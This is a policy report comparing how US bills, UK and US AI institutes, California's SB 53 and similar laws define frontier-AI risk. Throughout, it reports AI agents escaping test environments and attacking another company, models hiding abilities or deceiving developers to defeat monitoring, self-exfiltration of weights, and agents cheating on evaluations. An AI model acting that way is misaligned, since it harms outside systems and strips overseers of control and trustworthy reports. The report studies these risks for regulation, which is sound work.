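Five hypothetical incidents make the definitions easier to compare. Each involves a frontier model above the Hawley-Blumenthal computing threshold whose developer also supplies the Pentagon.

| Incident | American AI Security Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Gillibrand bill | 2023 order |
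|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign service steals a model's weights | No | Only as a risk of weaponization by an adversary | Yes | Not in the definition, but developers had to report how they protected weights |
| A model helps someone make a pathogen more transmissible | Yes | Yes, if that person counts as an adversary of the US government | Yes, unless the developer had already disclosed the ability | Yes |
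| An agent leaves its test environment and attacks another company | Only its ability to hack | Yes, as loss of control | Yes, as unauthorized autonomous action | Probably, through its hacking ability or evasion of control |
| A model hides its abilities from its developers, and nobody outside is harmed | No | Yes, as scheming | Yes, if the deception is material | Yes, if it is good enough at deception to pose a serious risk |
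| A widely used hiring tool discriminates | No | Possibly, as an erosion of civil liberties and labor markets | No | Not in the definition, though other sections address discrimination |

A model that hides its abilities is the hardest case for a security frame because it involves neither an adversary nor a victim, yet three of the four definitions cover it. Even a bill written for the Armed Services Committee includes deception that harms nobody, which suggests that thinking about national security does not always lead drafters to look for an enemy.

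The hiring tool fits the critics' claim much better. Only Hawley and Blumenthal's definition might cover it, and even then a lawyer could argue that bias in one product is not "significant erosion."

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers the most kinds of danger of the four texts, but it ties weaponization to foreign adversaries, foreign terrorist organizations and "another adversary of the United States Government". That wording might not cover an American who wanted to use a pathogen against other Americans. The bill's clause on loss of control could cover this case if the model broke its developer's rules by helping, but not if the developer had set none. The other three texts focus on whether a model can help with weapons, regardless of who uses it, which is the better approach for a danger that one person could cause.

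Theft also gets less attention than one might expect. Only Gillibrand's bill names it in its definition. The American AI Security Act, as Mills describes it, would have the NSA examine the model but not the security of the servers that hold its weights.

The attack by an escaped agent shows why it matters whether a definition describes abilities or events. The American AI Security Act covers only abilities. Gillibrand's definition covers unauthorized acts, so it can also apply to behavior that no examiner thought to test for, but only after someone discovers that behavior. A good rule would probably need to cover both abilities and events.

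### Why the lists differ

An obvious explanation for the differences is which agency is in charge. The NSA is expert in hacking, and the bill that relies on it has the shortest list. Another NSA bill, H.R. 3919 of 2025, lists abilities beyond hacking, but it was about the theft of models. Its definition of covered technologies, reproduced by congress.wiki, includes "model autonomy" and "self-improvement" alongside weapons and hacking, as abilities that would be dangerous if someone stole the model. It did not require anyone to examine whether a model might misuse those abilities on its own.

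The choice of lead agency cannot fully explain these differences, though. Gillibrand gave the Pentagon the leading role and still covered deception and unauthorized action. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful AI systems, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, according to an Axios report reposted by Congressman Mike Lawler as *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

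Nine days before they introduced the American AI Security Act, its sponsors introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which addresses AI agents that misbehave. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason for the earlier bill. That bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's civilian standards body, write standards for finding agents on a network, verifying who built them, detecting when they exceed their approved limits and cutting off their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and deploy agents. The standards would be voluntary for most other organizations.

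Gottheimer and Lawler divided the dangers between two bills. One would subject hacking and weapons risks to compulsory review by an intelligence agency. The other would have a civilian agency set mostly voluntary standards for dealing with agents that misbehave. This second bill is aimed at organizations that have agents on their networks. It might have helped Hugging Face notice intruders, but it would not require a developer like OpenAI to test whether its agents were likely to attack anyone.

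This division is some of the better evidence that framing shapes content, since the same two people wrote both bills in the same month. But it could also have arisen because NIST already writes cybersecurity standards, and tracking agents on a company's network is ordinary security work that doesn't require the NSA. Industry preferences may have played a part too. Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox endorsed the standards bill, and they might have been less enthusiastic about a compulsory one.

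Gottheimer's earlier statements suggest that loss of control was not dropped from the NSA bill during negotiations. *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), issued on 2 June, called for developers to share models with dangerous capabilities before release and gave cybersecurity risks and novel bioweapons as examples. The bill named much the same dangers three and a half months later. Gottheimer is also the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA, and that work may lead him to start with the agency's concerns.

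The American AI Security Act is the latest of the four bills and has the narrowest definition, even though it came two months after the Hugging Face breach. The other three included deception or loss of control before the breach. Timing therefore explains the differences poorly, because if lawmakers had learned about loss of control as incidents accumulated, the latest bill should have the broadest definition. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, also gave loss of control the same status as weapons. His amendment, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), lists help with weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a substantial reduction in people's ability to oversee, control or contain a system.

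The comparison can rule out the strongest form of the critics' claim, that a security rationale necessarily excludes misalignment. It does not establish a cause, because there are only four texts, the agency, sponsors and purpose all change together, and the 2023 order also came from a different administration.

### Whether broader texts fared worse

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026, so breadth has not yet made a visible difference to their outcomes. The Senate referred Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and almost a year later the two senators were still asking congressional leaders for a vote. The American AI Security Act was introduced shortly before the House left for a six-week recess, which gave it little chance to advance. Gillibrand's bill went to the Armed Services Committee.

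The 2023 order is the only one of the four that took effect, because a president could issue it without Congress. It was also the easiest to undo, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. The revocation ended both its evasion clause and its sections on discrimination.

Narrow bills have failed as well. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an office to review AI models for national-security risks and prohibited companies from deploying dangerous ones. The findings in the govinfo copy focus on biological, chemical, cyber, radiological and nuclear weapons. The bill expired with that Congress, but its failure is weak evidence of how narrow bills fare, because its sponsors introduced it on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before the session ended.

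Broader bills may face an additional obstacle if they name loss of control, because Trump has publicly denied that danger. In a September 2026 social media post quoted by Solender, he dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. His administration already accepts that models can help hackers. But the American AI Security Act conflicts with his position in another way, because it would make review compulsory, which he declined to authorize in Executive Order 14409. A White House that opposes regulation may reject a mandatory rule even if it covers only a few dangers.

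Supporters of the broader approach have begun to present loss of control as a security problem. In their September letter, Solender reports, Hawley and Blumenthal argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the threat to the country's "cyber infrastructure". In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety. Its announcement, quoted by Smalley, listed loss of control alongside catastrophic misuse and threats to national security. The Hugging Face breach made this argument much easier to make, because the agents did what any security official would recognize as an attack. Deception that harms nobody will be harder to present as a security problem.

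Gillibrand's bill may have the most practical route into law, although it binds the fewest companies. The Armed Services Committee, which received the bill, also writes the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. The fiscal 2027 drafts already contained provisions on reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon. If negotiators adopted a definition like Gillibrand's, a must-pass law could cover deception and unauthorized action without a separate vote on AI safety.

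## The British and American AI safety institutes renamed for security

The bills differ in sponsor, agency and purpose, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the security frame. Two government testing bodies allow a somewhat cleaner comparison, because each existed before and after its government changed the frame. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Neither body regulates companies, but lawmakers who write later rules will probably rely on their tests for evidence. Britain dropped bias and discrimination from its institute's work and kept loss of control. The US government gave its center tasks on weapons, hacking and foreign rivals, though in October 2026 the center also published guidance on AI agents that act without instructions.

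### Britain dropped bias and kept loss of control

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body the mission of minimizing surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It set out four areas for early evaluations:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, biology or chemistry
- societal impacts, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
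- system safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards withstand attack
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene

The document placed both safety and security in scope, so the founders did not see them as alternatives.

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the institute would study, and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

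Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle said in a statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 document, which made bias and discrimination part of one of the four evaluation areas. Kyle may have accurately described how staff had spent their time, but the government did narrow the institute's written mission.

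Kyle told Parliament that other parts of the department dealt with bias, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which he said supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination. That work is useful, but it differs from having a government laboratory test the most capable models for bias before and after release, as planned in the 2023 document.

Loss of control remained part of the British institute's work, and Kyle gave a security reason for keeping it. Citing the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He argued that Britain could not safely ignore such risks because it was putting AI into its economy and critical infrastructure. A model that fails in a power grid can threaten the country even if no enemy caused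 the failure.

The British version of security also includes ordinary crime. The criminal misuse team was to look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children, a harm to the public not listed among the four founding areas. The new frame removed one societal harm and added another. The added harm resembles the others on the list more in having an identifiable perpetrator, which biased software usually lacks, than in involving an enemy state.

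### The American center's new tasks

The American institute began with a more general mission. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (May 2024) set the goals of advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good safety practices and supporting coordination among institutions. It cited missing metrics and immature testing methods but did not list dangers to test for.

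Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced that mission on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new name contained neither "safety" nor "security", and Lutnick evidently meant the change to free companies from restrictions. But most of the center's tasks concerned security. It would evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

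The words "such as" leave room for other dangers. "Demonstrable" is more restrictive because it favors risks that people already know how to measure, but one reason to have a government laboratory is to find out whether less familiar risks are real. Officials could still have read the phrase to include misaligned behavior, since researchers had by then shown models deceiving people in experiments.

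Three of the center's six tasks concern other countries. The first is to compare American and rival systems and track international competition. The second is to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models, including backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior". The third is to help defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, although the center is a testing body. Covert behavior is close to what alignment researchers mean by scheming, but the second task covers it only in adversaries' systems. If an American model hid its abilities from its developer, the center would have to address the problem under its more general duty to evaluate risks to national security.

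| | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Evaluations of bias and discrimination | The goal of advancing the science of AI safety |
| Kept | Weapons, hacking, safeguards, loss of control | Testing methods, best practices, work with other countries |
| Added | Criminal misuse team, defense partners | Rival states' models, foreign influence, opposition to foreign regulation |

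Dislike of regulation, rather than the security frame, could explain the American changes. Carvao (2025) saw in the new name a turn from long-term risk reduction and public accountability toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness". On that reading, the administration kept the AI testing that served American industry or addressed the intelligence agencies' concerns, and would have dropped the rest under any name. The center's priorities in March 2026 fit this explanation at least as well as the security one. NIST (2026) listed five, including spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI and tracking competition with China. Two of the five, secure deployment and protection from adversaries, concerned security.

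By October 2026 the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. This renaming changed very little, since the task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* is almost word for word the one from 2025.

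### Chinese models in the center's public reports

NIST's news list for the center has 15 entries from the June 2025 renaming to October 2026, and five of them are evaluations of Chinese models. The list omits at least one more, CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. Most of the other entries concern measurement methods, standards for AI agents, or agreements with outside organizations. None is plainly an evaluation of an American model. Before the renaming, the institute had published two evaluations of American models jointly with its British counterpart.

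Many of CAISI's findings about Chinese models measure how far China trails the United States. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. When CAISI evaluated a later DeepSeek model in 2026, it put the American lead at roughly eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open model at its release in June, with hacking skills similar to those of an American model from February. These comparisons are useful to officials who set export controls, and to network defenders who want to know when criminals will be able to download a capable model.

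In its DeepSeek evaluation, the center also treated censorship as a risk to consumers and national security. So it does examine a societal harm when the model is Chinese. Security testing can apparently cover censorship, but a rival government's involvement makes it much easier to include.

The two bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026. One of the two main tests in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a set of 41 tasks built on recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

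The other test simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself "when directed to do so". The network had no active defenders, so the result may overstate what the model could do against a real company.

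These tests measured ability carefully, but the testers told Kimi K3 to attack and did not examine whether it would break into a network unasked, which was the more disturbing part of OpenAI's breach. The British institute took part in this narrow test even though its own research covers much more, so one joint report is a poor guide to what either body studies.

The American list also does not show everything the center does. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the center has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after deployment. It also tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable during the export-control dispute, and outsiders know the result mainly because Anthropic announced it. Gizmodo reported that officials told the center to stop publishing its reports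 on models. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether its private work covers more dangers than its public work or the same few. The center is more secretive about American models than about Chinese ones.

### Research on loss of control

Britain's institute kept a wide research program after it became the AI Security Institute. It studies alignment, control (how to oversee systems that may be somewhat misaligned) and autonomy, which includes whether models can copy themselves or evade control. It also studies how AI might influence people's views and how society can stay resilient as critical sectors adopt AI. Bias and discrimination are not among these examples, in line with the 2025 announcement.

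| Subject | British research | American publications since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and weapons | Cyber misuse, safeguards, chemical and biological weapons | Hacking tests of Chinese models, draft guidance on "uplift" |
| Alignment and loss of control | Alignment, control, autonomy | Guidance on control incidents, a post on cheating by AI agents in evaluations |
| Chinese models | Joint test of Kimi K3 | At least six evaluations, including the joint test |
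| Societal effects | Human influence, societal resilience | Censorship in DeepSeek's models, but no report devoted to the subject |

The table compares research areas with publications, so it shows which subjects each body takes up, not how much effort it spends on them. But Britain's work on control has produced results. The institute counted 19 unauthorized actions in its July 2026 tests, which are evidence about what models do unprompted as well as what they can do.

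The American center took up the subject later, in October 2026, when it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. The guidance (NIST, NSA and CISA 2026) is for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. It advises developers to watch for such behavior, be ready to shut agents down and notify the government.

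This counts against the critics' claim. Two of the three agencies behind the guidance exist to protect networks and secrets, yet they published a definition that applies only when no enemy is behind the agent's actions. An agency's habits evidently do not prevent it from recognizing loss of control, at least after a breach as conspicuous as the one at Hugging Face.

NIST had already held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, so the breach cannot be the whole explanation. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a report that covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks and misuse. The administration's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 had prompted this work.

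Still, the October guidance is voluntary. It covers how developers should prepare for an incident but does not commit the center to testing whether a given model is likely to cause one. The center's next major document was issued for public comment in late November. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) returned to the familiar subject of "uplift", the extra ability people gain by using a model.

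### The warning of a "dangerous narrowing"

On the day Kyle announced the British change, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a potentially "dangerous narrowing of focus". The essay compared the two terms to their use in air travel, where safety concerns faults in the aircraft and security concerns people who might attack it. By this analogy, an institute that studied only misuse would overlook faults in the AI systems themselves.

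The essay did not object to the word "security", and it advised American officials not to waste time arguing about names as long as their institute kept studying technical faults as well as misuse. Its main concern was that models that had already shown deception and resistance to shutdown might malfunction in electricity grids, financial markets or war.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) raised a different objection, that the partnership with the defense laboratory showed the government turning toward using frontier AI in defense. That use could endanger national security because the models have security flaws. A testing body that helps the military adopt a technology may also become less willing to find fault with it. But the partnership Kyle announced was for assessing risks, and the UK institute's later work on control suggests that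 it still looks for faults.

Others expected little to change. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, said that earlier policy had been "largely ineffective anyway". That is not very reassuring, since it implies only that there was little to lose. Sestito also warned against separating problems of bias too neatly from problems of content, because in practice they overlap.

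In Britain, the Center for AI Policy was right about the loss of bias work, but the institute still studies loss of control, the danger the center cared about most. Kyle's claim of continuity holds up fairly well, except that it presented the loss of bias work as no change. Work on loss of control may have survived partly because the staff already doing it stayed at the institute and the minister responsible defended the subject in Parliament. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", with no restriction to security.

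The warning fits the American center better. For more than a year, its public evaluations concentrated on Chinese models and on abilities that a person could misuse, and it has published no evaluation of an American model's tendency to deceive or escape. The October guidance corrects part of this. The two governments adopted a security frame within four months of each other, but Britain still listed loss of control as a subject while the American task list omitted it. The frame alone is therefore unlikely to explain the omission, especially since the American institute's 2024 goals had not included the subject either. The adopting government's political aims probably matter more. However, neither body now lists bias among its tasks, and Britain removed it explicitly even though its Labour government was not generally hostile to regulating companies. This is better evidence that security framing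 pushes out societal harms than that it pushes out misalignment.

### The House bill to put the center into law

Lutnick could remake the center with an announcement because its mission was not set by statute. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would set it in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the acronym CAISI and adding "security" to the name for the first time. The committee voted before the switch to "super intelligence", so the bill would also reverse that change.

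The committee disagreed more about the center's budget than its purpose. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

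Money also affects scope. A center with few experts can't study everything, and it is likely to choose existing hacking tests over research on whether models scheme, because that research is slower and may find nothing. Some of the narrowness that critics attribute to security framing could be the result of small budgets.

At the same committee meeting, Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned to amend a separate bill on data centers so that NIST could study how their energy and water use affects nearby communities. Rivas said the majority had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if the amendment came up, and she did not offer it. Babin replied that members should not assume the committee would automatically consider every amendment. The bill was about measuring resource use and did not need a security argument, but ordinary political opposition still kept a question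 about public harm from reaching a vote.

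## Frontier AI laws not written as security measures

This report compares the security measures with California's SB 53, similar laws in New York and Illinois, the European Union's rules for the most capable models, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would apply much of California's approach nationally. California's law, the EU rules and the federal bill all cover loss of control, and outsiders can learn more about their criteria than about those in the June executive order. But like most of the security measures, California's law and the federal bill don't cover discrimination, job loss or harm to children.

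### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law relies on the state's ordinary power to protect public safety. Companies report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes.

The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations. Its heavier duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These figures are public, unlike the threshold that the National Security Agency sets under the executive order. But they are a rough measure of danger and would miss a specialized biology model trained with less computing power.

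SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
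- evaded the control of its developer or user

The first item could have come from a security bill, but the other two need no adversary.

Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks, protect unreleased model weights and respond to incidents. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. This requires examining whether a model would misbehave without being asked to, which most of the security measures do not require. But the developer does this examination itself and chooses its own risk thresholds. It must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

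SB 53's duty to report incidents is weaker than its definition of catastrophic risk suggests. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was reported hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so it would not have counted as a loss of control. A model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring can count without injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

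SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation, but only if their work concerns critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, whereas the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would charge at least $1 million for each day of noncompliance.

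Much of the law's effect depends on how California carries it out. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that the state's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. On 18 November 2026, California recommended adding baseline safety standards that the state would set itself, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. These standards would address the main weakness of the framework rule, but the recommendations are not yet law.

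### Differences in New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect in January 2027.

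Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026. Its main addition is probably a requirement for outside audits, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a guide to the federal draft of June, says the draft would turn leading state laws on auditing, among other subjects, into national standards. SB 315 is therefore the most likely model for the national auditing standard.

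The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. It also defines that risk much more broadly, to include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

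Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires every signatory to assess four risks: hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so discrimination can qualify if it is serious enough. The four named risks will probably get most of the attention, and three of them also appear in American bills.

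The code treats a model's exfiltration of its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days. But signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and need to publish summaries only where that helps assess or reduce a systemic risk. The EU's rules cover more dangers than California's but guarantee the public less information about how each company handles them.

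### The FRONTIER Act's covered risks and audits

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes the bill's aim as a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. The sponsors had developed the bill as part of the Great American AI Act, their 269-page June draft.

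The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as SB 53 does. It adds help with cyber weapons to the first item. Like SB 53, it excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a military or surveillance program that caused a disaster lawfully would fall outside it. Duties increase with a company's size:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
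|---|---|---|
| Frontier | More than 10^26 calculations in training | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a risk framework, have an outside audit each year, register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Have a licensed outside body assess whether the protections are adequate |

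The annual audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework, so a company with a poor framework could pass by following it. The licensed bodies, called independent verification organizations, would have to judge whether the framework is good enough. They would report at least every six months and examine models that the developer uses only internally. Their licenses would depend on staying independent of the AI industry.

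Verifiers would apply a loose standard, under which protections are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of both. A verifier who expected enormous benefits from a model could therefore accept a substantial chance of disaster. The bill's definition also gives no method for valuing benefits such as new medicines so that they can be compared with deaths.

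The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the federal bill goes further than California's law on incidents, because three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm.

| Incident | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or alters model weights | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes |
| A developer loses control of a model | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes |
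| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls | If it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Same |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours |

This bill would very likely have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach within three days. But it does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that agents that left their test environment for a few hours and then stopped were never out of control.

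Another weakness of the bill is that the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

### Emergency orders and preemption

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify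 the order, and could then go to court.

Anthropic had none of these protections when it received Secretary Lutnick's export-license letter in June. The bill would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill might not prevent another such letter, because Lutnick relied instead on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a later Secretary could do the same.

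In return for national rules, the bill would preempt state requirements that frontier developers be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits and report incidents. Trahan's summary refers to "new" state obligations, which could suggest that existing laws would survive, but it then names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft limited preemption to three years. The July summary mentions no time limit.

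States could still enforce general laws, regulate those who deploy and use AI, and protect minors. California's whistleblower protections might also survive, since retaliation against employees isn't among the preempted subjects. The June draft protected whistleblowers, but the July bill does not. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that led the September letter on the White House framework, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees would have no channel for reporting violations.

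### Containment, near misses and the bill's prospects

The Hugging Face breach soon affected the debate over the bill. In the July announcement, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, cited a model that had broken out of its test environment (reproduced by Capitol Releases). In August another sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, proposed new language on containing models and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

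The July text requires a large developer to decide whether a model is safe enough to use internally and to send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but it doesn't set minimum standards for the isolated environments in which developers test their agents. Containment language would fill that gap. Commerce might set such standards when it writes the detailed rules for risk frameworks, but a reluctant department would find a statutory requirement harder to leave out.

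Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. The revision adds near misses, which would help regulators learn from failures that a developer caught in time, such as an agent that left its test environment but reached no outside system. It also covers models that deceive their developers, as the July text did, and adds an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. The July bill assigned most of its work to an Under Secretary for AI Security, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticized it for establishing that position in a single line of its definitions. In the announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan promised to release the full text later, so the exact definition of a near miss is still unknown.

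On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published their outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline is a further sign that members of both parties want AI safety legislation outside the defense bill, but it is not binding and the risks it covers may change.

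None of these federal proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the FRONTIER Act's introduction and its referral to the House committees on Science and on Energy and Commerce. If the bill isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Trahan, who sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell of Washington would be in line to chair the Commerce Committee. In October, Cantwell released her own framework, which gives the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). But President Trump can veto whatever they pass. Democrats may also be less willing to give up state laws than they were when they needed Republican votes to bring a bill to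 the floor.

### Misalignment and publication

The critics' claim is fairly accurate for misalignment. SB 53, the EU code and the FRONTIER Act all cover models that escape control, and the two American texts also explicitly include deception of the developer. Among the security measures, the annual defense law barely addresses these dangers and the June order does not address them. The Gillibrand and Hawley-Blumenthal bills are exceptions, and in one respect they go further than SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. They can cover deception that threatens nobody, while SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act focus on how a model might contribute to a catastrophe.

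The comparison supports the claim about secrecy more strongly. The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to seek public comment on its proposed rules, including the minimum requirements for risk frameworks and the rules for licensing verifiers. The June order gives outsiders no such opportunity.

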